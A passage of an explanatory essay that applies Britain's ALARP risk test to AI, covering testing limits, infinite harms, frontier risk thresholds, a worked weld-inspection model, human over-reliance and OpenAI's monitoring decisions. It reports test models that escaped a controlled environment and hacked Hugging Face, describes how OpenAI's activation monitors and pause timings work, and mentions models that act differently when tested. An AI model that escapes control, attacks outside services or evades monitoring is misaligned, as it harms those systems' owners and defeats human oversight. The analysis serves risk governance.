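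A limit on accidents like these could apply to an engineered virus or a cyberattack on a hospital network, but not to the 1,000 scattered deaths from the assistant's bad advice, because those are separate events. HSE recognises that the total of many small risks can be unacceptable even when each person's risk is low, but it leaves that judgment to the social and political response and gives no figure. So neither the individual limits nor the limit for large accidents covers the harm most characteristic of a mass product.

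### What it takes to prove that a risk is below a limit

The most direct way to show that a risk is below a limit is to run the system many times and count the failures. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

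Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

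The table applies this rule to HSE's figures and to a stricter one from US aviation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the aviation standard, which says that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

| Limit | Clean record needed for 95% confidence |
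|---|---|
| Worker's death: 1 in 1,000 a year | 3,000 worker-years |
| Death of a member of the public: 1 in 10,000 a year | 30,000 person-years |
| Broadly acceptable: 1 in a million a year | 3 million person-years |
| Accident killing 50 or more: 1 in 5,000 a year | 15,000 years at one site |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure: 1 in a billion flight-hours | 3 billion flight-hours |

The limits for individuals are annual, but people test an assistant one answer at a time. If someone asks it 1,000 questions a year, the risk from each answer must be below one in a billion to keep that person's annual risk below one in a million. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion answers without a failure.

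Even those numbers are too low for AI, because the rule's assumptions suit a batch of identical switches much better than an AI assistant. One is that the trials resemble real use. Koopman and Widen argue that self-driving cars may face a "heavy-tailed" set of hazards, in which many individually rare situations add up to a substantial risk. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 different flaws, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a failure in any one use. Together they cause a failure about once in 100 uses. A million test uses would reveal only about 9,500 of the flaws, and fixing those would leave more than 90% of the original risk.

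The rule also assumes that trials are independent and that the failure rate stays the same. Three million test questions built from a few hundred templates provide much less evidence than three million unrelated ones. After release, a user may publish a wording that gets past the assistant's filters, and thousands of people can then cause the same failure on the same day. The developer may also update the model, in which case the old trials were run on a system that nobody uses any more.

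Finally, testers have to recognise failures. A maintenance procedure with a missing step can look correct, and some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. Makers can therefore sell a new aircraft without first flying three billion hours of tests. Frontier developers can't yet rely on design evidence to the same extent because, as Koessler and colleagues note, people have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. Developers can't use trials to measure the risk of loss of control either, because they would have to release a dangerous model three million times and count the disasters.

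### When the harm has no upper bound

Some people fear that AI could cause human extinction, which raises a different problem for a test that weighs harm against cost. Feakins and colleagues observe that if releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in the risk assessment would appear to be infinite. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

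1. Releasing the model has some probability, above zero, of causing a catastrophe such as human extinction.
2. The harm of that catastrophe, H, has no upper limit.
3. A further safeguard would reduce the probability by Δp, which is also above zero.
4. A duty holder may leave out a safeguard only if C > D × Δp × H.

If H is infinite, the right-hand side of the formula is infinite too, and no finite sacrifice can exceed it. The developer must then adopt every safeguard that would help at all, however large the sacrifice. Not releasing the model is one such safeguard, so the developer must not release it.

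Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer may release a model once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But under the formula the improvement is Δp × H, which is infinite whenever H is. The disproportion factor doesn't help, because it multiplies the improvement, which is already infinite. A developer can therefore use ALARP to decide when to stop reducing the risk only if one of the premises is wrong.

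The second premise is the most doubtful. If H is infinite, a safeguard that cuts the chance of extinction by one in ten is worth no more than one that cuts it by one in a trillion, because both are worth an infinite amount. The developer could not decide which to install first. The argument would also apply to almost everything else. Withholding a model might slightly raise the chance of extinction, for example if the model would have helped to stop a pandemic. There would then be infinite harms on both sides, and the developer could not use the formula to compare them. Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs anything given up on earth, has a similar problem when more than one god might exist.

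Giving extinction a large but finite value avoids these paradoxes. Eight billion deaths at £1.65 million each come to about £13 quadrillion, more than a century of the world's economic output. A value based on what people will pay for their own safety is a poor guide to the end of humanity, and the total leaves out everyone who might have been born later, but it does show how the decision would depend on Δp. A £500 million safeguard that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would avert about £13 billion of expected harm, and the developer would have to adopt it. If the reduction were only one in a billion, the safeguard would avert £13 million. Its cost would then be 38 times its benefit, which exceeds any disproportion factor that HSE has cited, so the developer could leave it out. Nobody can measure Δp well enough to know which case applies.

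A developer also cannot safely reject the first premise merely because the probability seems tiny. HSE considers how bad the consequences would be when deciding whether a duty holder must consider a foreseeable but unlikely event, such as an earthquake. When the likelihood is highly uncertain, HSE assumes the event will happen and concentrates on the consequences. That works for a chemical tank, because assuming an explosion is a good way to decide how far away houses should be. But no safeguard could make the consequences of extinction tolerable, so a developer would have to rely entirely on preventing it.

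HSE can also refuse to weigh such harms. It believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable, "however small the likelihood", because their consequences are too extreme. It doesn't specify which consequences qualify. If extinction did, the developer would face a prohibition regardless of the price of the next safeguard.

### Too strict and too lax at the same time

Koopman and Widen object that ALARP can be both too strict and too lax for new technology. They compare it with the car industry's usual standard, the "absence of unreasonable risk". ALARP is stricter because a manufacturer that has met that standard must keep reducing the risk as long as this is practicable. But a new technology may have no practicable safeguards that would make its risk acceptable to the people affected. Its developer could then take every practicable precaution, still put people in serious danger, and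 describe the risk as ALARP.

A tolerability limit closes the second gap. When HSE finds no option that would reduce a risk to a tolerable level, it places the activity in the unacceptable region and considers a ban. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, for example, under 1967 regulations. The chemical is a potent carcinogen that passes easily from solid to vapour, which makes exposure very hard to control. HSE says such bans are rare because most risks can now be controlled. It will also consider a ban when experts think the controls are adequate but the public, through democratic processes, does not.

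This reply works only where a limit exists and someone can enforce it. A British factory that uses an AI assistant to draft maintenance procedures meets both conditions, because HSE's figures for workers apply whether a person or an assistant wrote the faulty instruction. But no British authority has set a limit for misuse or loss of control of a frontier model. Koopman and Widen's objection would therefore apply to a frontier developer that adopted the ALARP test without a limit.

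Setting an upper limit on risk doesn't resolve the complaint that ALARP is too strict. If a self-driving car is already safer than a human driver, people keep driving themselves, at greater risk, while its maker works on further safeguards. Koessler and colleagues report similar criticisms from other industries, where critics say ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. The complaint is strongest when delay causes deaths, and weaker when the extra safeguard is cheap and quick to add, as many are.

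### Whether the activity should exist at all

Radiation protection separates three questions that people discussing ALARP tend to treat as one. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations shape the law in many countries, bases its system on three principles. Justification requires a practice involving radiation to do more good than harm. Optimisation requires keeping exposures as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. Dose limits cap each person's exposure, except for patients receiving medical treatment.

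Shoe shops once used X-ray machines to show customers how well their shoes fitted. A shopkeeper could have shielded the machine, shortened each exposure and kept every customer's dose below a legal limit. The practice would still have failed the justification test, because a shop assistant can check the fit by pressing on the toe.

ALARP corresponds to optimisation, and HSE's tolerability limit to the dose limits. The UK government's *Ways of Working* likewise describes nuclear duty holders as subject to legal limits and responsible for "optimising" across safety and environmental requirements. But the ALARP test has no equivalent of justification, so a duty holder doesn't have to show that a job is worth doing. The duty holder may have to consider a safer way to do the same job, and the British rules on hazardous substances put avoiding or replacing a substance ahead of controlling it.

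ALARP doesn't require anyone to justify the activity that creates the risk. For most workplaces this is harmless, because few people doubt that society needs warehouses and power stations. It matters more for a frontier developer deciding whether to train a more capable model. The developer could install every reasonably practicable safeguard and show that its residual risk was ALARP without giving any reason to build the model. Frontier AI has no procedure like Britain's for radiation, where the government decides whether a new type of practice is justified, rather than leaving that decision to the company that wants to sell it.

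### Thresholds for frontier AI

Developers have mostly set limits on what their models can do, without saying how much risk they will accept. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, but they could define those thresholds in several ways. Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds, which are based on abilities such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm is allowed to be. Capabilities are easier to test, but they are only a rough guide to risk, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well society can defend itself.

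Their 2024 proposal combines risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A developer or, preferably, a regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. The developer would then trace the routes by which a model could cause harm and estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that amount. That level would become the capability threshold, which the developer would mainly rely on in day-to-day decisions. Risk thresholds would inform those decisions but not settle them, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

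Other industries have little agreement on where to set the limit. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the frequency that authorities accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. How a developer divides up its risks also matters. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch, then replaced them with a combined limit of about 100 in a million. A developer with separate thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control could meet all of them and still have a total risk that nobody had agreed to.

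Choosing a baseline is harder. Counting only the risk that a new model adds often makes sense. But if a developer treats its competitors' future models as part of the background, its own model may seem to add very little. Every developer can reason this way, and each can then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more demanding proposal in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, published the essay as their personal view. They reviewed five developers' frameworks as of March 2025 and found that none gave a figure for the residual risk the developer would accept or a process for estimating residual risk. They want each developer to start with the total risk from its work, including dangers nobody has thought of yet.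 Each should also publish how reliable it believes its safeguards are and how much residual risk it will accept, and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits.

They argue for a total because no one can tell from a list of known dangers how much it leaves out. A developer may have excellent safeguards against every item and still be exposed to something nobody foresaw. They accept that the first estimates would be partly guesswork, but say that publishing them would at least let outsiders see what a developer believes and challenge it. Koessler and colleagues are more cautious about such figures. Their worry about artificially low estimates applies to a total as much as to any single risk, and most strongly to the unknown dangers, where no one could prove the developer wrong.

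The halting rule that Collman and colleagues propose would add the justification step that ALARP lacks, since a developer would have to show that its work was worth the risk. But it would not replace a tolerability limit like HSE's upper limit, which is meant to hold however large the benefits are. Under the halting rule, a developer that expected its model to cure most diseases could use those benefits to justify a very high risk of catastrophe, including to people who had never agreed to the trade-off.

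## A worked case: an AI model that helps inspect welds

An organisation considering a narrow AI tool can often quantify both sides of the ALARP test, because it can count the tool's mistakes. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Three of the paper's five authors list HSE among their affiliations.

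Welds hold together pipelines, pressure vessels and bridges, and a flawed one can leak or burst. Inspectors therefore X-ray some or all of the welds on a project and examine the images, called radiographs. Examining a radiograph can take minutes, while the model almost instantly sorts it into one of four classes: no anomaly, cracking, porosity (gas bubbles trapped in the metal) or lack of penetration (weld metal that doesn't reach the full depth of the joint). Earlier research had shown that a model can classify radiographs this way, and Di Francesco and colleagues ask when a firm should let it do so.

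### What the model gets wrong

They tested the model on 246 radiographs whose true condition they knew. The results form a confusion matrix, a table that counts the images by true class and predicted class.

| Model's answer | Sound welds | Cracked welds | Porous welds | Welds lacking penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 72 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Cracking | 1 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Porosity | 4 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
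| Lack of penetration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 |

The model was right 231 times, or 94% of the time, but that figure doesn't distinguish between types of error. The five false alarms would lead to needless repairs. The nine damaged welds that it passed as sound, two cracked and seven porous, could fail in service.

Model risk, as Di Francesco and colleagues define it, is the expected cost of acting on a model's outputs. With a limited number of conditions and outputs, their formula is

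R = Σₛ Pr(s) × Σₒ Pr(o | s) × I(s, o)

Here s is the true condition of the weld and o is the model's output. Pr(s) is how common the condition is, Pr(o | s) is how often the model gives that output for a weld in that condition, and I(s, o) is the cost of what the firm then does. The firm multiplies the three for every combination of s and o and adds up the results. If nobody acts on the model's output, the only risk is the cost of developing the model.

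In the example, a manual inspection costs £350. Repairing a crack costs £1,000, lack of penetration £3,000 and porosity £500. About three-quarters of failures are minor, such as a leak, and cost around £50,000. The rest are major, such as a rupture, and cost £240,000 on average. The average failure therefore costs £97,500. The firm bears that cost for each unrepaired lack of penetration, half of it for each unrepaired crack and a tenth for each unrepaired case of porosity.

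Di Francesco and colleagues take the probabilities from the confusion matrix and allow for the small number of tests by, in effect, adding one imaginary result to each cell. The model missed 2 of 64 cracked welds, so they use an expected miss rate of 3 in 68, or 4.4%. For a cracked weld that the firm leaves entirely to the model, the sum is as follows.

| Model's output | Probability | What follows | Cost | Probability × cost |
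|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anomaly | 3/68 | The crack stays in the weld | £48,750 | £2,151 |
| Cracking | 63/68 | The firm repairs the crack | £1,000 | £926 |
| Porosity | 1/68 | The firm pays for both repairs | £1,500 | £22 |
| Lack of penetration | 1/68 | The firm pays for both repairs | £4,000 | £59 |

The total is £3,158. (Di Francesco and colleagues get £3,155.79 using random samples instead.) Missed cracks account for more than two-thirds of the total, although the model misses fewer than one crack in twenty.

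### Inspector, model or both

The firm can have an inspector read every radiograph or act on the model's output alone. In the hybrid option, the model reads every radiograph and an inspector checks only the welds it labels as cracked or lacking penetration. These are the expected costs per radiograph, including repairs and failures.

| True condition | Manual | Fully automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
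| No anomaly | £350 | £92.55 | £43.82 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,155.79 | £3,440.96 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424.17 | £2,282.77 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,501.77 | £4,825.18 |

The hybrid is cheapest for sound welds and manual inspection is cheapest for every kind of damage, so the best choice depends on what share of welds are damaged. Compared with manual inspection, the hybrid saves about £306 on each sound weld. If the three kinds of damage are equally common, it costs about £1,666 more on each damaged weld. The hybrid is therefore cheaper overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. If all the damage were cracking, that threshold would be 87.2%.

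Some of these inputs are weakly supported. The model missed none of the 60 welds that lacked penetration, so its extra cost on those welds comes entirely from the imaginary results. Including them is reasonable, since zero misses in 60 welds is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%. The porosity costs also don't follow from the printed confusion matrix. Recalculating them gives about £2,150 for full automation and £2,030 for the hybrid, which lowers the break-even share slightly, to 83.8%.

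The hybrid leaves just as many defects in service as full automation, because the inspector sees only the welds in which the model has reported serious damage and never the ones it wrongly passed. When the model reports serious damage in a sound weld, the inspector's check prevents a needless repair. To catch missed defects, the firm would have to send the inspector some of the welds that the model had cleared, perhaps those on which it was least confident.

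### What more testing is worth

Di Francesco and colleagues also ask how much the firm should pay to learn more about the model. Their method, value of information, compares the expected cost of the best choice today with that of the best choice after further tests. Tests are worth paying for only if they might change the decision.

For welds that lack penetration, the best choice today is manual inspection, at £3,350. But the model's true miss rate is uncertain. If it were below about 1 in 290, full automation would cost less and the firm could switch. Recalculating from the confusion matrix gives about a one-in-five chance of this, and the average saving would then be about £170 per weld. One-fifth of £170 is roughly £33, so perfect knowledge of the error rates would be worth about £3,300 for 100 such welds.

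Di Francesco and colleagues give £5,107 for the same 100 radiographs. The higher figure seems to include the value of learning how much a failure would cost, which no test of an image classifier can reveal. Both figures are upper limits on the value of testing, because real tests leave some uncertainty. They also apply only if all 100 welds lack penetration, and a firm that knew this wouldn't need to inspect them. On a real project the firm must choose one method for a mixture of welds, so it would have to calculate the value of testing for the whole mixture.

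The method directs testing to where the results could change a decision. In this example, more tests on sound welds would have no value, even though the model sometimes misjudges them, because no plausible result would make manual inspection the cheaper option for those welds.

### Where the calculation falls short of ALARP

According to Di Francesco and colleagues, model risk is ALARP once further verification would cost more than the benefit it brings. That is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, whereas the ALARP test would require the firm to keep verifying past the point where cost equals benefit.

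The break-even share shows how much this matters. For an example not in the paper, suppose the firm treats manual inspection as the safeguard and multiplies the hybrid's extra cost on damaged welds by a disproportion factor.

| Disproportion factor | Share of welds that must be sound | Damaged welds allowed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (cost-benefit analysis) | 84.5% | 155 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 58 |
| 10 | 98.2% | 18 |

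A project with 100 damaged welds in every 1,000 could therefore use the hybrid under the paper's rule, but not if a factor of 3 were applied. These percentages are approximate, because the extra cost includes some repair costs and the factor should apply only to harm to people.

A larger problem is that Di Francesco and colleagues' failure costs don't separate injuries from damaged equipment and lost production. Even a major failure averages £240,000, about a seventh of the £1.65 million that HSE used in 2008 as the value of preventing one death, so the example can't describe a vessel likely to kill someone when it bursts. If every major failure also killed one person, about 97% of welds would have to be sound for the hybrid to break even, with no disproportion factor applied.

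Testing is also only one of the things a firm could do, and it reduces risk only if the firm acts on the results. Even if a firm knew its model's error rates perfectly, so that more tests were worthless, there could still be a cheap safeguard it hadn't adopted. The example compares only three options, so it can't rule that out. A firm that already inspects every weld by hand would face a further obstacle, because HSE rarely lets duty holders relax a control to save money.

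Di Francesco and colleagues tell auditors to look for evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable and that reducing it further would be disproportionate. Their calculation is a useful part of that evidence because the firm has to write down what each kind of error costs and who acts on the output, which an accuracy score of 94% doesn't include.

### The inspector who never makes a mistake

The example assumes that a human inspector classifies every radiograph correctly. Di Francesco and colleagues call this unrealistic, but use it to compare the model with the best possible inspector. The assumption matters because, with their costs, full automation becomes cheaper on cracked welds if the inspector misses more than about 3.8% of cracks. For lack of penetration, the threshold is 1.2%.

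Real inspectors do miss cracks. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, showed five people simulated X-ray images containing 105 weld cracks twice, about a week apart. A typical crack had to be about 33 microns deep, roughly a third of the thickness of a sheet of paper, before an inspector had an even chance of seeing it. That depth differed by about 6 microns between two of the inspectors. In an early trial, inspectors who could adjust the image contrast missed far more cracks, so the researchers fixed the settings and started again. They deliberately chose many cracks near the limit of visibility, so we can't tell from their results whether a working inspector misses more or less than 3.8%. A firm would have to measure its inspectors' miss rate on its own welds.

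If the inspector can miss cracks too, the firm also has a reason to have both the inspector and the model read every radiograph. Suppose 1 weld in 100 is cracked and the inspector misses 5% of the cracks. If the model caught nearly all of the missed cracks, it would avert about £23 of expected failure costs per radiograph. The inspector would have to recheck the roughly one in ten sound welds that the model wrongly flagged, which would add an average of about £35 per radiograph. That is about 1.5 times the benefit, so the second reading would fail a cost-benefit test, but the firm would have to use it under a disproportion factor of 2. HSE also tells its inspectors of hazardous industries to expect duty holders to use new technology unless they can demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally".

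However, the £23 figure is based on the assumption that the model and the inspector miss different cracks. Xia and colleagues found that differences between cracks mattered much more than differences between inspectors. A very narrow crack X-rayed from a slightly wrong angle leaves almost no trace on the image for either the inspector or the model to find. The model adds little if it misses the same cracks as the inspector.

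### When the tool is a general-purpose assistant

The weld model can give only four answers. A general-purpose assistant might write that it sees "a faint line near the root, probably superficial" and suggest another look next year, which doesn't fit any column of a confusion matrix. The firm could make the assistant choose from a fixed list, but any advice it adds can still affect what the inspector does, and the harm from bad advice depends on how the inspector interprets it.

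Whether a weld is acceptable can also depend on what it is for. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Welding?* (Khvatskii, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an expert judged 95 photographs of real welds and accepted 43 for recreational vehicles and boats but only 12 for aircraft. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, did better on photographs from the internet than on these new ones. The expert had rejected more than 60% of the real welds that GPT-4o accepted for farm equipment. Even with a newer model, a firm should test the assistant on the firm's own images, since the assistant may have seen public ones during training.

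Another approach is to leave the detection to a specialised model. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' *InsightX Agent* (2025), a general model directs a purpose-built X-ray defect detector and checks its findings against the image. A firm can still count the detector's outputs. But the general model can discard a finding as a false alarm, so the firm has to test the two models together as well as the detector alone.

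The counts go out of date when the model is updated. Di Francesco and colleagues want firms to review the safety case whenever a model is retrained, which is manageable when the firm does the retraining. But the supplier of a general-purpose assistant may change it without regard to the firm's schedule. The firm could rerun its 246 radiographs after each update, but a test that small could miss a serious decline. If an update doubled the miss rate for cracks, the expected number of misses among the 64 cracked welds would rise from two to four. An unchanged model would miss four or more about one time in seven by chance.

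### Users who stop checking

Firms usually deal with an assistant's unpredictable outputs by having a person check them, but that person may gradually stop looking. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a factory trial in which operators looked at the part 82% less often once an AI system took over much of the inspection. This lightened their visual workload, as the paper says, but the system's defect detector was only about 85% accurate. A firm that relied on those operators to catch the detector's mistakes would have lost most of their attention. The trial didn't measure whether more defects got through.

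People who use AI agents for office and software work describe a similar drift. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of software practitioners checked the result once the agent had finished, and 25.2% felt that their attention was limited or had declined. Some of the users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) deliberately checked less to save time, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic was also using it to argue for fewer requests. Experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt agents more often, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026),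 so some of their oversight has changed form instead of disappearing.

Open-ended answers are harder to check because they contain misleading signs of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent style or citations as evidence of accuracy. Effort matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when doing so took extra work.

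It is less clear how far this applies to trained inspectors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online participants judged unfamiliar cases. But in a mammogram study that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%. By contrast, reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) caught most of the AI's mistakes when checking court requests for rulings against people who had not responded, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from its bad advice.

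Checkers can also trust a tool too little. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 Siemens factory workers inspect images of circuit boards with an AI's help. The AI alone detected 92.9% of the defective boards. Workers who saw only its numerical score detected 82.0%, partly because they often overruled it when it was right. Workers who also saw a heatmap of the suspicious areas detected 93.0% and took no longer. Adding a human check can therefore lower the detection rate, and an inexpensive change to the display can restore it.

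An inspector should also read the radiograph before seeing the assistant's opinion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people the 122 questions on which an AI was least confident, much as a firm might send an inspector its model's doubtful cases. When the AI was wrong and people could see its answer, they adopted it more than half the time. People who worked on parts of the question without seeing the AI's answer didn't show the same pattern.

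A firm can use the same formula to estimate the cost of inattention. Suppose an inspector rereads every radiograph after the model. If the inspector overlooks 10% of the cracks that the model missed, the expected failure cost is about £215 per cracked weld. If the inspector has largely stopped looking and overlooks 80%, that cost rises to about £1,720, and the firm still pays £350 for every reading.

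The firm could detect this by adding images with known defects to the inspector's queue and counting how many the inspector catches. Xia and colleagues suggest using simulated images to evaluate both the algorithm and the human inspector. One test image for every 50 real ones would add about £7 to the cost of each radiograph, plus the cost of making the images. If 1 weld in 100 were cracked and the tests kept the inspector's miss rate at 10% instead of 80%, they would reduce expected failure costs by about £15 per radiograph. The firm would then have to adopt the tests even without a disproportion factor, unless making the images cost more than about £8 per radiograph.

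## What a frontier developer can count as too great a sacrifice

The firm in the weld example could price a safeguard to within a few pounds per radiograph, but a frontier developer's safeguards may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Many also take time, which matters to a company whose rivals are only a few months behind. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed part of what it had given up after its own models attacked another company, so we can apply the ALARP test to a real decision of this size.

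### The break-in and the bill

In July 2026, some models OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

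In early August OpenAI also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might be good enough at cyberattacks to reach the "critical" threshold in its frontier safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the safeguards that the company then adopted. A new monitoring system probably costs the most to run. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

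OpenAI puts the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the computing power used to run models. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If half of a developer's computing power went to inference and it monitored half of that, the overhead would be about 5% of the total.

OpenAI also lost time. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, while the company trained on a smaller scale and looked for more evidence that its models would behave as intended.

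Time is part of the sacrifice under the definition in *Edwards*, but a company loses less than two weeks of work in a two-week pause, because its engineers and many of its chips can work on something else. A pause by itself also prevents very little harm, because the same run starts two weeks later with the same dangers. The benefit comes from what the developer does in the meantime. OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring, so it makes sense to treat the pause as part of the sacrifice made for those improvements.

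### Should OpenAI have been watching in July?

No regulator could have held OpenAI to the ALARP test that month. A regulator with that power would have had to decide whether monitoring was reasonably practicable given what a careful developer knew at the time. The Supreme Court ruled out hindsight in the case of the deafened knitting workers, so the break-in alone cannot prove that OpenAI should have expected it.

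In OpenAI's favour, no recognised good practice required developers to monitor every test. The company had put its monitoring where it thought the risk was highest, on frontier training runs and on models its own staff were using. OpenAI says it chose these because they could combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks, but a test in which a capable model uses tools has much the same features.

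Anthropic, a competitor, had also seen the danger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that February, included a plan to log all of the company's critical development work and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. A plan is weaker evidence than an established practice, but it shows that a developer could foresee the problem five months before the break-in.

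Pachocki's admission is harder to judge. An employer that checked carefully and still misjudged a risk has a much better defence than one that never checked. But this mistake concerned a model under test. Developers test models because they don't yet know what the models can do, so a low estimate made beforehand is a poor reason to leave the test unmonitored.

Cost probably counts against OpenAI as well. It already had a monitoring system, and covering one more group of tests would have cost much less than covering all of them. It is less clear how much the monitoring would have helped, because the August targets allowed up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, and a fast agent can do a lot of damage in that time. But OpenAI would have had to prove that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and it would probably have failed because the cost was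 so modest. A developer that leaves a similar test unmonitored today has an even weaker defence, because everyone in the industry now knows what happened in July.

### How much risk the monitoring must remove

OpenAI gave its overhead as a percentage, so the dollar figures here are invented. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on the computing it would monitor, making the overhead $200 million. It fears that escaped agents will shut down hospital systems and values that harm at $1.5 billion, equivalent to several hundred deaths at HSE's 2008 figure. The risk is close to the tolerability limit, so the disproportion factor is 10.

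Under the ALARP formula, the smallest reduction in probability that makes monitoring compulsory is

Δp = C / (D × H) = $200 million / (10 × $1.5 billion) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points a year. If the developer instead feared a $10 trillion catastrophe, equal to a little under a tenth of the world's annual output, the reduction would need to be only 2 in a million.

| Disproportion factor | Reduction needed if the harm is $1.5 billion | Reduction needed if the harm is $10 trillion |
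|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 percentage points | 20 in a million |
| 3 | 4.4 percentage points | 7 in a million |
| 10 | 1.3 percentage points | 2 in a million |

Here the choice between the two harms changes the threshold more than 6,000-fold, while the disproportion factor, which lawyers argue about, changes it only tenfold.

The reduction in probability is just as uncertain. Suppose one engineer thinks there is a 2% chance each year that agents will escape and cause the $1.5 billion harm, another thinks the chance is 4%, and nobody has the data to say who is right. Both expect monitoring to halve it. On the first estimate, monitoring averts $15 million of harm, and ten times that is less than the $200 million cost, so the developer may leave it out. On the second, it averts $30 million, and ten times that is more than the cost, so the developer must adopt it.

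A good safety record wouldn't settle the argument within anyone's career. Monitoring can't remove more risk than there is, so the developer could avoid the duty to monitor by showing that the total risk of such an escape was below 1.3% a year. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 225 years without an escape. For the $10 trillion harm, it would take 1.5 million years.

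Developers can also get the wrong answer by considering one danger at a time. Suppose monitoring cuts the chance of the hospital attack by 1 percentage point and the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in a million. The first reduction is worth $15 million and the second $10 million. With a factor of 10, neither reduction alone would justify spending $200 million, but together they would, because ten times $25 million is $250 million. The same system guards against both dangers, so the developer has to add the values of the two reductions.

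If the full system still seemed too expensive, the developer would have to work out the cost of a smaller one. Monitoring only the riskiest tenth of its work would cost $20 million, and the developer would have to pay that even if it reduced the risk by only 0.13 percentage points. But to find the riskiest tenth, the developer needs to know which models are dangerous, and OpenAI got this wrong in July.

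### Losing ground to less careful rivals

A developer may worry more about falling behind competitors than about the computing bill. Anthropic has made the fullest public case that competition should limit what a careful company has to do alone. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, reports that in 2023 the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

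Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which did not prove that they were dangerous but meant the company could not argue that they were safe. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, although the company had met its earlier standards "at reasonable costs", some later ones might be impossible for any company to meet alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

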